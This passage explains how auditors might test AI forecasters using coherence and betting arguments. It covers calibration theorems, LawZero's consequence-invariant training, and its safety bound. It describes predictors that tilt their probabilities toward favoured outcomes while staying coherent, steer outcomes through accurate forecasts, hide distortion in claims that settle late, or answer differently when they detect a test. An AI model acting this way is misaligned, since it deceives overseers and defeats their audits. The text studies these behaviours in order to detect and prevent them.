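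A forecaster can also avoid exploitation by being completely certain. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. It prices every claim at 1 if the claim is true in that imagined world and at 0 if it is false, so even the full linear program finds no profit. Dragonevskiy's example is a coherent believer in a flat Earth. A bettor who relies on logic alone cannot rule out either imagined world. Logical induction would eventually expose both forecasters if the deductive process published stock prices or measurements of the Earth, because those facts would contradict their beliefs.

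An auditor can at least detect suspicious certainty, such as the extreme answers the larger Qwen models gave even about invented objects. Dragonevskiy measured certainty with an entropy-based score that is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for an answer of 0 or 1. SmolLM3 scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real objects than on invented ones, as a knowledgeable model should.

Removing a contradiction does not supply the missing knowledge either. In one of Dragonevskiy's later tests, a program replaced a small model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, without any training. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 percent on pairs of claims and negations, but fell from 50 to 47 percent on pairs of paraphrases, because forcing two answers to agree can make the right one wrong.

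### Passing tests without knowing the weather

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated against observed outcomes in the long run. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a method. The method must involve chance, because otherwise Nature can make the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

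The forecaster can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose between two forecasts, such as 0.49 and 0.51. The weather is fixed before the toss, so it can't depend on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a finite number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomized method passes just as often with no knowledge at all. The proof first supposes that Nature must reveal its probabilities before the forecaster moves. The forecaster could then announce them and would almost certainly pass. By the minimax theorem, which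 also links sure profits to distance from coherence, one randomized method does as well without the revelation.

V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, describes a version by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that covers any countable collection of well-behaved tests at once. V'yugin adds that this requires forecasts to become more precise over time, because every forecasting method with fixed precision fails some test.

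These results resemble the construction of a logical inductor, where MarketMaker contains no mathematical knowledge but its prices come to reflect the patterns that traders could profit from. A forecaster that passes a broad class of tests this way has matched the patterns those tests detect, but has no understanding that would help with anything else.

These forecasters use the outcomes so far to choose the next forecast. A finished language model can't do this if it answers each question in a separate session and isn't told how its earlier forecasts turned out. Calibration requires forecasts of rain near 1 if it always rains and near 0 if it never does. Without knowledge of the weather or feedback, the model can't ensure calibration in both cases. The negative results therefore apply mainly to models that receive outcomes during the test, or that a developer retrains between audits.

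### What limits on computation change

Sandroni's theorem sets no limit on how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found that it can need an enormous amount. They describe a fast test that a forecaster without knowledge of the future can pass only by solving very hard problems.

The 2006 version of *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* includes a simpler test based on factoring. The tester reads the sequence of wet and dry days as bits that encode a number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. The forecaster passes if the list is wrong. If the list is right, the tester computes the probability that the forecasts gave to that list once the number was known, and fails the forecaster if that probability is below a small threshold ε.

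A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails only if a list with a probability below ε turns up, and the chance of that is below ε. To pass whatever number comes up, an ignorant forecaster must give its correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling lists from the forecasts, usually within about 1/ε attempts. The tester's work is easy because multiplying numbers and checking whether they are prime are both fast.

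A more elaborate test in the same work requires an ignorant forecaster to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Fortnow and Vohra also show that no forecasting method can ignorantly pass every test that takes somewhat more computing than the method itself. The tester runs the method and builds a sequence by choosing, for each day, an outcome that the method considers at most 50 percent likely. After ten days, the method has given that sequence a probability below one in a thousand. If the sequence occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it such a low probability.

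So a tester with limited time can defeat ignorant forecasters, provided that the outcomes may contain hard problems. It is less clear how much this helps with rain or elections, where the outcomes don't include solutions to problems like factoring. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) surveys other ways around the negative results, such as narrowing the range of possible worlds or testing several forecasters against one another. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) takes the first approach. It assumes that the order of the outcomes carries no information, and constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate.

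Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error, which a forecaster can always make tiny, and a refinement error, which depends on how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 0.5. Another says 0.9 on half the days, of which 80 percent turn out wet, and 0.1 on the rest, of which 20 percent turn out wet:

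| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A bettor who knows only the forecasters' records can profit only by betting against the better forecaster, selling shares at 0.9 that are worth 0.8 on average. To profit from the forecaster who always says 0.5, a bettor needs to know which days are likely to be wet. So when no bet is profitable, the reason may be that the bettors have as little information as the model.

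### Coherent answers that favour an outcome

Passing coherence tests also doesn't show that a model's answers are free of any preference about what happens. Suppose a predictor starts from honest probabilities P(w) for each possible world w, multiplies each by exp(U(w)), where U is larger for worlds it favours, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

Q(w) = P(w) × exp(U(w)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of all the products. If there are two equally likely worlds, and U is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, the honest probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 become 0.73 and 0.27. The new numbers still form a probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists. If the predictor computes all its answers from Q, they pass every check on negations, conjunctions and conditional claims.

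Testing how the predictor learns from evidence would not help either, because multiplying the prior by exp(U) and then updating on data gives the same result as updating first and multiplying afterwards. The tilted predictor therefore behaves exactly like an honest Bayesian who started with a different prior, and an auditor can't tell the two apart from their answers alone.

A bettor who can wait for outcomes has a better chance. Suppose the auditor asks many independent questions of this kind, and the favoured outcome really occurs half the time. A bettor who knows this can place stakes that multiply their money by 1.86 when the favoured outcome fails and by 0.68 when it occurs. This typically turns 1 into 20 after about 25 questions. If U is only 0.1, the favoured outcome's price is 0.525, and reaching 20 takes about 2,400 questions.

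But the tilt may affect only claims that never settle during the audit. Let L be the claim that a new reactor design will run for 30 years without an accident, and let E be the claim that it will pass its first annual inspection. Suppose that each honestly has a probability of 0.5, and that L has a probability of 0.8 if the reactor passes and 0.2 if it fails. Two predictors favour L with U = 1. One tilts its whole distribution, while the other leaves E alone and tilts only the chance of L given each result:

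| Predictor | E | L | L if E is true | L if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Tilts everything | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Tilts only the long run | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

All three rows are coherent. The second predictor overprices E, so a bettor can detect the error after enough inspections. The third prices E correctly, and for 30 years nobody can profit from its price for L.

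Sometimes bettors learn nothing even from the final outcome, because the forecast helped cause it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues construct a mathematical version, in which a number moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor can keep the number near 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and no bet will reveal that it is steering, because all its forecasts are accurate.

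### Removing the incentive in training

LawZero aims to prevent such preferences from forming instead of testing for them afterwards. In consequence-invariant training, nothing that shapes or selects the Predictor may depend on what happens when people use its answers. The rule covers the training objective, each update and the choice among saved versions of the network. The Predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for those effects.

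Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, using two futures that share the same past and have the same prior probability, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss. If the labels of the two futures are swapped throughout, consequence-invariant training must treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treats the original. Training that rewarded the Predictor for bringing about heads would fail this test, because the swap would change the reward.

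In the example of the moving number, the swap exchanges left and right. A predictor that respects it and pushes the number right at −5 must push it equally hard to the left at 5, so it can't steer towards 10 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, where the two sides mirror each other. Protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work. They also warn that the requirement is difficult to test or certify from a system's answers. A constant predictor has the symmetry too, so finding it in the answers is little evidence of their quality.

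The safety theorem concerns what training might produce by accident. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with releasing no answers at all. The Bayesian posterior is the judge of that increase. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses, and the theorem gives the bound

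chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines because the overall chance is an average over the bands. The result depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

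They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. In the tilted predictor, a single rule, multiplication by exp(U), changes all the answers in a coordinated way, so the number of wrong answers is a poor guide to how rare such a predictor is. R could be much larger if networks can easily represent rules of this kind.

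For C, the argument is that training contains no signal in favour of the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence. This is a good reason to expect less steering than from a system trained on users' approval, but it is not a measurement. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

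Besides the theorem, the complete safety argument requires that the honest posterior be safe to use behind the guardrail and that the prior and the data be neutral. A tilted predictor is equivalent to an honest one with a tilted prior, so if someone built a preference into the prior, training could succeed perfectly and still reproduce it. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze deliberate manipulation of the prior or the data, misuse, or honest mistakes.

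### What linked questions can still reveal

Coherence tests can still catch a distortion that isn't carried through consistently. Suppose the undistorted probability that a user makes a toxin is 0.6, and the probability that a user who has made it goes on to harm someone is 0.5. The probability of harm by this route is then 0.30. If a predictor reports 0.03 instead, so that the guardrail lets an answer through, but leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, its reports contradict each other. To avoid this, it could lower the probability of making the toxin to 0.06. But that number must also be consistent with other claims, such as the purity of the ingredients and the success rate of similar reactions, and chemists can check some of these.

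Each linked question thus forces the predictor to distort another answer or expose a contradiction, and somebody may be able to verify some of the distorted answers. An auditor looking for a hidden preference should therefore build chains of questions that lead from the sensitive claim to claims that will settle soon. The reactor example shows the limit of this method, since a predictor can confine its distortion to claims that don't settle.

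Bets can also reveal that a model changes its answers when it recognizes a test, a behaviour that Bengio and colleagues note in recent studies of AI systems. The auditor asks the same question twice, worded once like an evaluation and once like ordinary use. If the two prices differ, the auditor is guaranteed a profit, just as when two paraphrases have different prices.

Irrelevant details in a prompt can greatly increase incoherence, as Andrews and Sarkar found, so the auditor needs to know how much the answers differ between two equally ordinary prompts. The claim's truth also must not depend on whether the model is being tested. "Releasing this answer will hurt someone" really is less likely to be true in a test, where nobody will act on the answer, whereas the truth of a claim about a chemical's boiling point is the same either way.

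The ordinary-looking questions also have to pass for real use. If the model recognizes both versions as tests, its answers may match, and the bettor will find no profitable bet. Questions taken from real use, with private details removed, are harder to recognize as tests than ones an auditor invents. A model that distorts its answers in the same way everywhere will still pass this comparison.
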